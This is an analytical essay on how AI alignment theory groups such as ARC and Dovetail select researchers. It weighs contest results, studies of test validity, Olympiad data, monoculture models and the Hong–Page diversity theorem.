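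Karnofsky is the best counterexample to the claim that people need research-level mathematics, and probably to the claim that they need much formal training. But he had spent a great deal of time discussing AI with Christiano, which few people can do, and ARC knew whose proposals it was judging. He also wrote that he wouldn't be excited about his own ideas as progress on alignment. He expected, however, that a general technical background would be very important for anyone hoping to do well enough for ARC to hire them, though he thought much of the rest was asking naive questions until the answers made sense.

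Other readers reported their progress in the same discussion. A manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, who had done some machine learning but no safety research, took a week off work to try. The manager found a proposal that survived the listed objections to one family of strategies, but a very similar new objection defeated it. A software engineer with 15 years' experience followed the first part of the report easily and much of the rest with difficulty. Another reader found the vocabulary overwhelming and wondered whether this meant they were unsuited to the work.

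As a rough standard, an ARC employee suggested that someone with a degree in mathematics or computer science who had never thought about alignment would be a "pretty good fit" for alignment research if they produced a decent proposal after about 30 hours of reading, questions and work. The employee added that failing to do so proved little. Karnofsky took no longer than this. He had no such degree, but he had spent years discussing the subject. If the standard is fair, his familiarity with the problem made up for some of the technical training he lacked.

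A machine learning engineer in the same discussion had thought of two strategies in about two hours. They seemed so easy that the engineer assumed they rested on a misunderstanding and did not want to waste ARC's time by sending them in. ARC replied that it would like to see them. A screening test can't correct for people ruling themselves out, since they never take it. Karnofsky had said ARC worried that potentially good recruits were doing this because they overestimated how much experience they needed.

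The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About one proposal in six won a full prize, at an average of about $7,800. ARC had reserved $50,000 for a promising idea that it had not considered, or one that would take a new idea to break. Since no prize exceeded $20,000, no entry seems to have met that standard. ARC was also willing to reward good ideas it had already thought of. A prize therefore shows that someone understood the problem and could make a competent proposal, which is roughly what an employer wants to know about a beginner, but it doesn't show that they advanced the research.

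ARC has not published the winners' educational backgrounds. One recipient of an early award commented on the LessWrong copy of *Prizes for ELK proposals* that they had been on the forum for about a month. This suggests that someone new to the forum could do well quickly, though such a person may already have studied mathematics for ten years.

### Prizes for solving a mathematical problem

The Alignment Research Center's next contest was open to anyone in principle but much harder to win. *Prizes for matrix completion problems* (2023) offered $5,000 for each of two self-contained questions about positive semidefinite matrices. A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if vᵀMv is never negative for any vector v. Tables of correlations have this property and are an easy way to see the problem.

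Suppose quantity 1 has a correlation of 0.9 with quantity 2, and quantity 2 has a correlation of 0.9 with quantity 3. Nobody has measured the correlation x between 1 and 3. The full table is positive semidefinite only if its determinant is not negative, so

−0.62 + 1.62x − x² ≥ 0

which means that x must lie between 0.62 and 1. Filling the gap with 0 would give a table that no real quantities could have.

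If we add a fourth quantity that has a correlation of 0.9 with quantity 3 and −0.9 with quantity 1, the same calculation using quantity 4 shows that x must lie between −1 and −0.62. But x must also be at least 0.62, so the table can't be completed, even though each of the four given correlations is possible on its own.

ARC's first question was whether an algorithm can detect such contradictions quickly in a very large matrix. For a matrix with n rows and m filled-in entries, the running time should grow roughly in proportion to n times m. A proof that no such algorithm exists, under an assumption already in the literature, would also win. In the second question, ARC asked for a similarly fast way to fill in the gaps when a valid completion must exist. ARC wanted solutions as clear and easy to verify as a paper at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

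Nobody solved either problem in full. The Alignment Research Center's *Matrix completion prize results* lists three partial prizes of $500. One went to Elad Hazan, a computer scientist at Princeton, for solving a related problem and pointing ARC to a paper. Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos shared another for an analysis they had posted as a comment. Shalev Ben-David won the third for showing that the question reduces to computing a known quantity, the gamma-2 norm. ARC concluded that the problems were hard and that it was probably not overlooking a simple solution.

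ARC still thought a weaker result might be possible, in which the running time grows as a power of the required precision instead of its logarithm. *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, January 2024) presented solutions of this kind. Such a method might need ten or a hundred times as much work to get an answer ten times as precise, where ARC had hoped for only a small fixed addition.

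These problems mattered to ARC because it was trying to explain neural networks with heuristic arguments. Some quantities, such as a variance, can never be negative, and ARC had wanted its estimates to be non-negative too, in every direction v at once. The failed search for a fast algorithm suggested that this goal was too ambitious. Eric Neyman of ARC then proved that no fast estimator can have a closely related property along with the others ARC wanted, unless two classes of computational problems that nearly all experts believe are different are actually the same. ARC weakened its goal to guaranteeing a non-negative estimate in one direction at a time, given a proof for that direction. Research-level mathematics changed ARC's agenda, and someone without it could not have proved Neyman's result.

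| Contest | What entrants had to do | Entries | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 4, 2018 | Submit work on alignment | 10 | 4 prizes of $2,500 to $7,500 |
| ELK prize, 2022 | Propose a training strategy that needs a new counterexample | 197 | 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000; 24 of $1,000 |
| Matrix completion prize, 2023 | Find a fast algorithm or prove that none exists | Not published | 3 partial prizes of $500 |
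| AI Alignment Awards | Contribute a new idea on one of two alignment problems | 118 | 7 prizes of $5,000 to $16,000; 5 of $1,000 |

The last row comes from *Winners of AI alignment awards research contest*. The contest's two problems were corrigibility and goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. About one submission in 17 won a full prize, but the contests' standards differed too much for a comparison of success rates to mean much.

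People could enter the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) matrix contest without knowing anything about alignment, and its ELK contest without having studied mathematics beyond school, though neither kind of entrant was sure to do well. ARC doesn't regard either contest as a test of its main research. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), it says its earlier prizes have "either been more pedagogical or less central to our agenda".

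The new contest is more central to alignment theory. Entrants receive the weights of a randomly generated neural network and must estimate its average output over random inputs with limited computation. The obvious method is to run the network on many inputs and take the mean. ARC hopes that algorithms that work directly from the weights will do better, because it eventually wants to find rare and dangerous behaviour that sampling would miss. A program scores entries by mean squared error, so entrants can win the main prize without a degree or ARC's approval of their ideas. A separate prize goes to the algorithm ARC likes best.

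ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling. But the best-performing methods in the first phase tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers therefore made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase, to help the kind of method ARC favours. This was fair, since the contest exists to advance a particular line of research, but it shows that even an exact score depends on someone's choice of what to measure. The two phases offer $150,000 in prizes in total, and entrants can submit until 17 October 2026. The winners' backgrounds, if the organisers publish them, could be better evidence than those of the ELK winners.

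### A thousand hours of agent foundations

The first Dovetail fellowship shows what a small group did with several months, rather than the few days or weeks of a contest. It was organised by Alex Altair, an independent researcher in his mid-thirties without a conventional academic career. In *Work with me on agent foundations*, Altair (2024) told applicants that he considered himself "the equivalent of a second year grad student" in mathematics. He was confident in his research taste and comfortable leading the project, but warned that they might know more mathematics than he did. Depending on experience, a fellow's role could range from Altair's intern to his mentor.

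His four fellows, three of them chosen from the 14 applicants, worked remotely for $25 an hour. By mid-February 2025 they had worked about 1,000 hours in total, which cost about $24,000 of a $60,000 grant.

The fellows took about three months to get up to speed, which was twice as long as Altair had estimated and the whole planned length of the fellowship. They wrote four explanations of existing results, two posts with small original results, and two posts that set out new ideas without formalising them, but no papers. Altair thinks agent foundations usually takes longer than three months to yield anything worth publishing, and that similar programmes that do produce papers tend to have experiments to run or an established researcher in charge. He also accepted some of the blame.

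He had assigned four separate projects but had not kept up with their technical side, partly because he let all the fellows follow their own interests, which left them little to work on together. In three years of research he had not produced a result of his own. But he was making good progress through the graduate mathematics curriculum by himself, could hold his own in technical conversations, and had received almost entirely positive feedback from the people he led. He was leaning slightly towards leading others instead of doing the research himself.

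Altair's case shows that someone can found and run a theory group without a record of proving theorems. It is harder to judge whether he can run it well. A professor of mathematics might have noticed sooner which of the four projects was making no progress, but might not have offered a beginner up to five meetings a week, as Altair did. With four fellows and no comparison group, we cannot tell how much of the slow start was due to his mathematics, the fellows' mathematics, or the subject itself.

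The long introduction suggests that mathematical maturity saves less time than people who screen strictly for it assume. Altair had turned away some applicants for having too little mathematics, and those he accepted still needed three months to learn the field's own ideas, though weaker mathematicians might have needed six. If he had not extended the fellowship by four months, he would have lost his fellows at about the time they were ready to begin.

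## What research on hiring says about tests of this kind

No alignment organisation appears to have published a comparison of applicants' mathematics test scores with the quality of their later research. The unsigned analysis of MATS's selection process compares test results only with other selection scores. Employers who write about their work tests tend to express confidence in them without giving data. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026) describes paid tests that may take five hours. Hiring managers help to design the tests, and staff mark the answers without knowing whose they are. The funder believes that a good test result often reveals more than an impressive CV or a strong interview, but it gives no figures on how high and low scorers did in their jobs.

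A small theory group would find it hard to measure how well its own test of mathematical maturity predicts performance. Psychologists express a test's validity as the correlation between scores at selection and later performance, which is 0 if the scores don't predict performance and 1 if they predict it perfectly. Suppose the true correlation is 0.33 and the group has hired 20 people. Its data would typically give a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.67, which covers both a useless test and an outstanding one. The group would need about 70 hires for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing that correlation from zero. For now, the best evidence comes from other jobs and from mathematics competitions.

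### Validity in ordinary jobs

For more than twenty years, psychologists relied on Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary of how well 19 selection methods predict job performance. Work samples, in which applicants do a piece of the job, had the highest figure, followed closely by tests of general cognitive ability and structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions. In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that many of these figures were too high. They went back to the meta-analyses (pooled results from many studies) behind the summary, added newer ones, and checked how each had adjusted its results.

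Observed correlations usually understate a test's validity, so researchers adjust them. Supervisors' ratings are an unreliable measure of performance, and this alone weakens the correlation. Sackett and colleagues usually assume the ratings have a reliability of 0.60, so they divide the correlation by the square root of 0.60, which raises it by 29 per cent.

Range restriction also weakens the measured link between test scores and job performance. An employer who hires only high scorers can compare only high scorers, and the differences between their scores may be too small to predict much. If the employer hires the top half of applicants by test score, the spread of scores among those hired is only about 60 per cent of the spread among all applicants.

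Few studies record how spread out the applicants' scores were. Earlier researchers often calculated a correction from those few and applied it to all the others. But most of the others were concurrent studies, in which psychologists test people who already work for the employer. The employer had usually hired them by some other method, such as an interview, which narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that both methods favour the same people. Sackett and colleagues found no correlation much above 0.5 between different methods. They calculate that even at 0.5, hiring the top 30 per cent by one method reduces the spread of scores on the other by only 10 per cent.

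This reasoning greatly lowered the estimate for cognitive tests. Schmidt and Hunter had used a large set of American studies with an average observed correlation of 0.28. Adjusting for unreliable ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. The second correction assumed that workers' scores were only 67 per cent as spread out as applicants' scores. Sackett and colleagues consider this implausible because the employers had not used the test to hire anyone, and a later set of 264 similar studies gave a figure of 94 per cent. They dropped the range restriction correction, added other studies, and arrived at 0.31 from 884 studies of about 89,000 people.

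The estimate for work samples fell by slightly more, but because of newer data rather than the removal of a correction for range restriction. The old figure came from a 1974 review. A 2005 meta-analysis of 54 studies, which made no such correction, found an average correlation of 0.26, or 0.33 after adjusting for unreliable measures of performance.

| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | Level that validity should exceed in nine settings out of ten |
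|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job-knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Structured interviews now have the highest average validity, but it varies a great deal between settings, so a cautious employer might prefer a job-knowledge test or a work sample. But the average scores of Black and white Americans differ by 0.67 standard deviations on work samples and 0.54 on job-knowledge tests, compared with only 0.23 in structured interviews. An employer who replaces a good structured interview with a written test may therefore turn away more Black applicants without predicting performance any better.

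### The dispute over range restriction

*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenges the reasons for leaving concurrent studies uncorrected. Other critics complain that the re-analysis mostly removes old corrections without replacing them with better ones. They also think that it should have accounted for the complexity of each job, and that it is too early to downgrade cognitive tests.

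If the employers in the concurrent studies had originally chosen their workers using something very like the test under study, range restriction could be severe and the new estimates too low. Sackett and colleagues accept this but think such cases are rare. They also prefer an estimate that may be slightly too low to one that may be far too high. Even if they assume less reliable ratings and the most range restriction they find plausible, their estimate of the validity of cognitive tests rises only to 0.36.

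A theory group that tested its own staff would probably be one of the rare cases in which scores vary noticeably less among staff than among applicants. It would have hired its staff largely for their mathematics, using problems and interviews that overlap heavily with the new test. If the old and new methods had a correlation of 0.8 and the group hired one applicant in ten, the spread of test scores would be about a quarter smaller among staff than among applicants, on Sackett and colleagues' figures. A weak correlation between test scores and job performance among staff would therefore be poor evidence against the test.

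A fellowship could get better evidence by testing every fellow on arrival and hiding the scores from the people who later judge the fellows' research. Some of the American studies used a similar method, in which a government employment office tested applicants and employers hired without seeing the results. The fellowship would also have to admit some people who were likely to score badly, which few selective programmes would want to do.

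### How far the estimates carry over

ARC's three-hour test of puzzles is partly a work sample, but it also draws on mathematical knowledge and general reasoning, so it doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table. The estimates for those three kinds of test range from 0.31 to 0.40, so the choice of row matters less than whether evidence from ordinary jobs applies to theoretical research at all.

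Most of these studies measured performance by supervisors' ratings. Such ratings are less reliable for complex jobs, and alignment researchers disagree about what good work in their field looks like. If mathematicians who value theorems judge a new researcher, a proof test may predict their ratings very well even if the theorems turn out not to matter. High validity would then show that the test picks people these mathematicians will approve of.

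Alignment applicants may also be unusually alike in mathematical ability. If their scores were only 60 per cent as spread out as those of applicants for an ordinary job, a validity of 0.33 would fall to about 0.21. But if the critics are right that job complexity matters, cognitive tests should be more predictive than average in a field this complex.

The ranking of methods is also less certain than it looks in the table, because supervisors rated different things in different studies. A 2017 analysis that Sackett and colleagues cite used only studies in which the same people had taken both a cognitive test and an assessment centre, a series of exercises that simulate the job. The assessment centre had a validity of 0.44 and the cognitive test 0.22, although separate meta-analyses had ranked the cognitive test higher. ARC's day of onsite interviews may resemble an assessment centre more than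 its puzzles do, and could well be the better predictor.

Given all this, 0.33 is a reasonable guess for a well-made proof test, and 0.5 is an optimistic one.

### Olympiad scores and later research

Mathematical Olympiads are closer in content to a proof test, and researchers can follow contestants for decades. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students solve six problems worth 7 points each. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, matched the 4,710 contestants from 1981 to 2000 with records of doctorates, publications and citations in mathematics. After adjusting for country and year, they found that each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. Points on the harder problems were stronger predictors than points on the easier ones. Gold medallists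 were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from ten leading mathematics departments.

This is strong evidence that scores on hard, closed problems predict success in mathematical research, especially because everyone in the sample was already among the best young mathematicians in their country. But Agarwal and Gaule point out that research involves forming concepts and hypotheses as well as solving problems. They do not claim that people must do well in contests to succeed as mathematicians.

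Most leading mathematicians have no record at the IMO. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) studied 2,125 people who won major prizes in science and mathematics between 2010 and 2023. About one in 56 IMO gold medallists had won such a prize, compared with one in 862 graduates of Caltech, the most successful university in the comparison. But former IMO contestants won only about 13 per cent of the mathematics prizes, so an institute that hired only former contestants would have missed the winners of the other 87 per cent. Some of those winners were at school before the contest became popular, so the figure exaggerates how many people a contest open to everyone would miss. Even so, the findings strongly support interviewing gold medallists but hardly justify rejecting applicants without a gold medal.

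Contestants from low-income countries were also 16 percentage points less likely to take a mathematics doctorate than contestants from rich countries with equal scores. They produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations. The gap in publications is about as large as the gap associated with a 13-point difference in score, out of 42 points.

Agarwal and Gaule could not establish the cause of the gap. Contestants from poorer countries may have trained harder for the same score, or they may have been using the contest to get into a good university and had less interest in mathematics itself. They may also have worked at weaker universities, or needed to earn money sooner. If the last two reasons explain much of the gap, a proof test is fairer to these applicants than a requirement for original theorems, because it doesn't penalise them for opportunities they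 never had. An employer that offers a salary and good colleagues would also remove some of the obstacles that lowered their output.

Training affects scores as well. *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 620 outstanding students from 44 countries. Some were offered an 18-week online course in combinatorics, and the others received an equivalent e-book and study plan. The offer raised scores in a later exam by an average of 0.16 standard deviations, although about half the students who received it hardly took part. For those who stayed fully engaged, the estimated gain was 0.66 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 57th percentile to the pass mark on a test that passes the top fifth. The exam covered the same subject as the course, so general preparation would probably help less with an unfamiliar test. Economists are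 also studying whether the American Olympiad summer programme raises later mathematical output, but they appear not to have published results yet.

### How many good researchers a test turns away

Suppose that 1,000 people apply, the top 200 by test score pass, and 100 of the 1,000 would turn out to be the best tenth of researchers. Suppose also that scores and later performance are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and that performance rises steadily, on average, with the test score. If the correlation between them is ρ, the share of the best tenth who pass is

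(1 / 0.1) × ∫ φ(y) × Φ((ρy − 0.84) / √(1 − ρ²)) dy, for y from 1.28 upwards

y is a person's later performance, in standard deviations above the average. The best tenth starts at y = 1.28, and the pass mark is 0.84 standard deviations above the average score. φ is the height of the bell curve at y, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of a given point.

Researchers in the best tenth perform on average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If test scores correlate with performance at 0.33, their expected score is 0.33 × 1.75, or about 0.58 standard deviations above the mean, which is below the pass mark. Most of them therefore fail, though they are still about twice as likely to pass as an applicant picked at random.

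| Correlation | Applicants who pass | Best tenth who pass | Best tenth turned away | Share of the best tenth among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20 in 100 | 80 in 100 | 10% |
| 0.33 | 20% | 39 in 100 | 61 in 100 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 51 in 100 | 49 in 100 | 26% |
| 0.33 | 50% | 73 in 100 | 27 in 100 | 15% |

Even with a correlation of 0.5, the test rejects almost half of the best researchers. With a correlation of 0.33, it also rejects about 48% of the top 1%. That figure may be too pessimistic, because the Olympiad studies suggest that the link between scores and achievement is especially strong for exceptional mathematicians. That evidence applies to alignment only if exceptional alignment researchers resemble exceptional mathematicians.

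An employer with few places may still be wise to use the test. Suppose it has four posts and time to interview 20 people. If it picked the 20 at random from all the applicants, it would expect to meet two of the best tenth, compared with four if it picked them at random from those who passed a test with a correlation of 0.33. Turning away the 61 excellent people who failed does it little harm, since it could never have hired most of them, and 39 others are still available for its four posts.

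This reasoning depends on having many more good applicants than places. With 30 applicants, only three belong to the best tenth, and there is about a 23 per cent chance that all three fall below the same pass mark. A group with so few applicants would do better to pass half of them and spend the extra time on interviews, because it would then lose 27 per cent of the best applicants instead of 61 per cent. Dovetail, which had 14 applications for its first fellowship, could have interviewed everyone.

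A rejected applicant may also give up on alignment altogether, and the field then loses work that the employer never counted as a loss. The harm is smaller if the applicant can go to another employer that selects people differently.

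## Whether a mathematical screen produces a hiring monoculture

A field has a hiring monoculture when its employers select by the same signal and so hire people with similar training and habits of thought. If every theory group selects for mathematical strength, every group may reject someone who finds good problems but writes poor proofs.

People who worry about a monoculture in alignment theory claim that the researchers have similar training, that employers rely on the same signal, and that the research is worse as a result. Each of these claims could be true without the others. Employers with very different tests may all hire mathematicians if hardly anyone else applies, and a team of mathematicians may do better work than a mixed one.

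### The training of theory researchers

In January 2026 ARC listed five full-time researchers but didn't give their degrees. MATS's notes on ARC's mentors describe the training of four of them. Dovetail's *Contributors* page listed five people in May 2025.

| Group and date | Person | Training |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, January 2026 | Jacob Hilton | Doctorate in set theory |
| | Victor Lecomte | Doctorate at Stanford, with research in computational complexity |
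| | Eric Neyman | Doctoral study of algorithmic Bayesian epistemology |
| | George Robinson | Doctoral study of algebraic number theory |
| | Wilson Wu | Not stated |
| Dovetail, May 2025 | Alfred Harwood | Doctorate in physics |
| | Daniel C | Master's student in applied mathematics |
| | José Pedro Faustino | Undergraduate in mathematics and computer science |
| | Dalcy Ku | Undergraduate, subject not stated |
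| | Alex Altair | Left college twice |

Seven of the ten studied mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, and nobody lists a degree in philosophy or a social science. The two groups therefore draw on similar subjects, but they differ greatly in level. At least four of ARC's five researchers had reached doctoral study, while Dovetail's group included students and a leader with no degree. Cymbalista, who became a Dovetail fellow in November 2025, is a physics undergraduate who had known about AI safety for only about a year.

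Ten people are too few to describe a field, and Dovetail's list is well over a year old. The count also leaves out Iliad's staff and the other mentors on MATS's theory track, who may be more varied. In May 2026, the mentor of one stream in that track wanted people with a background in law, economics, politics or history to work on how to hold AI agents accountable. Another stream, on a mathematical theory of learning, looked for publications as evidence of research ability in applicants for its theoretical work.

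ARC loosened its requirements for MATS fellows between June and August 2026. By August, it had added physics and computer science as alternatives to a mathematics background. It had also required the ability to do productive research without a formal problem statement, the skill that conceptual thinkers are most likely to have, but MATS listed this as only a preference by August.

Most openings in the wider field call for something other than mathematical maturity. Theory is one of MATS's seven tracks. Of the streams that MATS displayed alongside ARC's, eight had the label "empirical" and two had "theory", with one stream counted in both groups. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science*, a job advertisement current in June 2026, describes suitable applicants as having strong hands-on experience of training models, so a brilliant set theorist might be a poor candidate.

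Older figures show the same spread of education levels but not of subjects. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported that MATS had 63 scholars and 20 mentors in the winter of 2023–24, and that 48 per cent of the scholars were still studying for a degree. The scholars worked on all kinds of AI safety, so the theorists among them may have had more training than these figures suggest.

The similarity at ARC and Dovetail is therefore a feature of theory groups and probably not of AI safety as a whole. Their screens also may not have caused it, because mathematicians may simply be the people who want to do this work.

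### What happens when employers share a test

Suppose a strong candidate applies to three employers and has a 60 per cent chance of passing each one's test. If the results are independent, the probability of failing all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent. That probability rises to 40 per cent if the employers share a single test. The candidate passes with 1.8 employers on average in both cases, but under the shared test the candidate passes with either all three or none.

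Real tests fall between these cases. If the results of any two tests have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of failing all three could be about 23 per cent.

However, independent tests also give weak candidates more chances to be hired. A weak candidate who passes each test 20 per cent of the time has a 49 per cent chance of passing at least one of three independent tests, compared with 20 per cent if all three employers share a test. To decide whether sharing a test is harmful overall, we need to look at the quality of everyone hired.

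*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two employers who each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each employer can use its own private ranking or a more accurate ranking available to both. The private rankings contain independent errors, but if both employers use the shared ranking, they see the same list.

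The employer that hires second faces a problem under the shared ranking. It gets the second person on a list whose first choice has already gone. With a private ranking of equal accuracy, it would often get its own first choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan call the condition under which this is an advantage a preference for the first position:

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

Here π₁ and π₂ are the true values of the first and second candidates in one ranking, and σ₁ is the value of the first candidate in an independent ranking of the same accuracy. The condition means that when two rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second choice. The model's other condition is that an employer hiring second does better when the rival that hired first is less accurate, because such a rival is more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

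If both conditions hold, there is always a shared ranking that is more accurate than the private ones and that each employer would choose whatever the other did, but that gives the two of them worse hires in total than if both had kept private rankings. Suppose a shared ranking starts out exactly as accurate as the private ones and gradually improves. At some point, an employer whose rival uses the shared ranking becomes indifferent between using it too and keeping its own. The total value of the two hires when both use the shared ranking then equals the value of a first pick from a private ranking plus the value of a second pick from a private ranking, made after a rival has picked from the shared one. If both had kept private rankings, the first pick would be worth the same and the second would be worth more, because the rival would be less accurate. A slight further improvement makes each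 employer strictly prefer the shared ranking, while the total stays below what private rankings would have given.

An invented example with three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0, shows the size of the effect. It uses the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan study, in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In each group's private test, every wrong pair halves the ranking's likelihood, so the test puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time. In the shared test, every wrong pair multiplies the likelihood by 0.46, which raises that figure to 60 per cent.

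| Tests used | Expected value of group 1's hire | Expected value of group 2's hire |
|---|---|---|
| Each group uses its own | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| Group 1 uses the shared test, group 2 its own | 63.8 | 61.4 |
| Both use the shared test | 61.8 | 61.8 |

Each group gains by using the shared test, whatever the other does. Both therefore adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7 per cent of the time under the shared test, compared with 11.6 per cent under separate tests.

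The loss is only about half a per cent and appears only in a narrow range of accuracy. If the shared test ranked the best candidate first less than about 59.3 per cent of the time, the groups would not both choose to use the test. Above about 60.5 per cent, they would hire better people by sharing it. At 70 per cent, each would expect a hire worth 65.7.

The effect of sharing also varies across Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples. In one with three candidates, sharing lowers the total by about 4 per cent, while in another with three employers and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. The loss can be much larger if a bad hire does more harm than good. But sharing has no effect under one standard model of ranking errors, and under another, with 15 candidates, the second employer does better with its rival's list than with an equally accurate one of its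 own. The paper therefore shows that a monoculture can reduce the quality of hiring even when nothing unusual goes wrong, but it gives no reason to expect a large loss in any particular field.

Theory groups don't share a ranking in this sense. ARC has set its own puzzles, Kosoy asks for theorems and Dovetail asks for a project proposal, so an unlucky mistake at one won't necessarily be repeated at the next. MATS comes closer because its central reviewers can remove someone from every theory stream at once. The model also assumes that all employers value candidates in the same way, but Kosoy and Ngo probably wouldn't want the same person.

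But separate tests are little help to someone whom they all undervalue for the same reason. Suppose an applicant is excellent at finding important problems but has only a 10 per cent chance of passing any serious mathematics test. The applicant would fail three independent tests 73 per cent of the time. If one of the three employers instead set an exercise in criticising an argument, which the applicant had a 60 per cent chance of passing, the chance of failing everywhere would drop to 32 per cent. This applicant benefits much more when employers test different skills than when they only write their own mathematics questions.

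New employers could make the choice of signal more important. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment, are founding an organisation that aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. *Sequent* (2026), their announcement, states that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Tsimerman and Critch's institute is hiring dozens more theorists. Either could soon employ several times as many researchers as ARC, and if both chose people mainly for their mathematics, much of the field would depend on that judgement.

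### The Hong–Page theorem

Research need not suffer even if employers hire similar people. Lu Hong and Scott Page made the best-known argument that it would, claiming in 2004 that a diverse group can outperform a group of the best individuals. In *Making the Difference*, Page explains that people with different tools can improve one another's solutions, so a combination of tools can be worth more than the sum of its parts.

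Their main evidence is a computer simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. Each problem is a ring of 2,000 points with random heights between 1 and 100, where a higher point stands for a better answer. Each problem-solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12, such as (12, 4, 5). This one checks the point 12 places to the right and moves there if it is higher. It then does the same with 4 and 5, and repeats the cycle until none of the three steps leads to a higher point. There are 1,320 such lists.

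In a group, the first member climbs as far as it can, the next continues from there, and they keep taking turns until none can improve the answer. Grim and colleagues compared a group of the nine solvers that scored best individually with a group of nine chosen at random, on 1,000 different rings. The random group did better in 97.6 per cent of the runs. Its average height was 94.82, about 2 per cent higher than the other group's 92.53.

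The best individuals do worse together because they tend to be alike. On one ring, all nine had both 4 and 12 among their step lengths. When one got stuck, the others had few new steps to try.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which rests on these assumptions:

- No solver ever makes an answer worse, and a solver who tries again from its own stopping point gets no further.
- Every solver sometimes stops short of the best answer.
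- Wherever the group is, except at the best answer, at least one available solver can move it on.
- One solver is better than all the others on average.

The theorem compares two groups of equal size. One is a random draw from the available kinds of solver. The other consists of the best individuals from a much larger crowd, also drawn at random. With probability one, there are group and crowd sizes at which the random group outperforms the group of best individuals.

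Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is close to a restatement of its assumptions. She also found that it was false as stated, because it lacked a condition ruling out ties between different answers. She explained the proof with a die whose six faces stand for six kinds of solver. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce all six kinds, and the assumptions guarantee that all six together find the best answer. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly produce at least fifty copies of the best solver, so the "fifty best" are all copies of that solver and get stuck wherever it would alone.

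Thompson argues convincingly that the theorem has no bearing on hiring. No employer can hire fifty copies of one applicant. Two mathematicians with the same degree may still have different ideas, and they can divide the work.

She also reproduced the simulation but disputed its interpretation. Groups she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She took this to mean that randomness rather than diversity explained the result.

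Later writers mostly defended the simulation. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Kuehn called Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but found her discussion of randomness valuable. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), Singer argued that diversity does explain the random groups' success and that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure it. Hong and Page's measure compares two lists position by position, so it counts (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though they contain the same steps. A group can score highly and still have few steps to try. Grim and colleagues add that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones.

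Grim and colleagues' own criticism is more relevant to hiring. On a completely random ring, success on one problem doesn't predict success on the next, so the "best" solvers are merely lucky. They smoothed the rings so that nearby points had similar heights. Solvers who did well on one smooth ring then tended to do well on others, which is a minimum requirement for calling anyone an expert. On these problems, groups of experts usually beat more diverse groups, though the outcome also depended on how the members worked together and how many methods were available.

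*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) presents a theorem in the same framework with the opposite conclusion. It compares a group that gives up as little ability as possible to achieve full diversity with one that gives up much of its diversity to preserve ability. The second group does better, even if its members can disagree.

A coach choosing a relay team should obviously take the fastest runners, and Mayo-Wilson notes that many people generalise from such cases to teams of every kind. Mayo-Wilson takes the Hong–Page model to show only that it isn't true by definition that the best individuals make the best team.

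### Whether the argument applies to a theory team

The theorem's assumptions don't hold for a group like ARC. Its members may all get stuck on the same problem, as people did on matrix completion, and there may be no one available who could help them past it. They also can't always tell whether a step is an improvement. In the ELK exchange they often could, because a good counterexample defeats a proposal, but researchers can disagree for years about whether a new definition is better.

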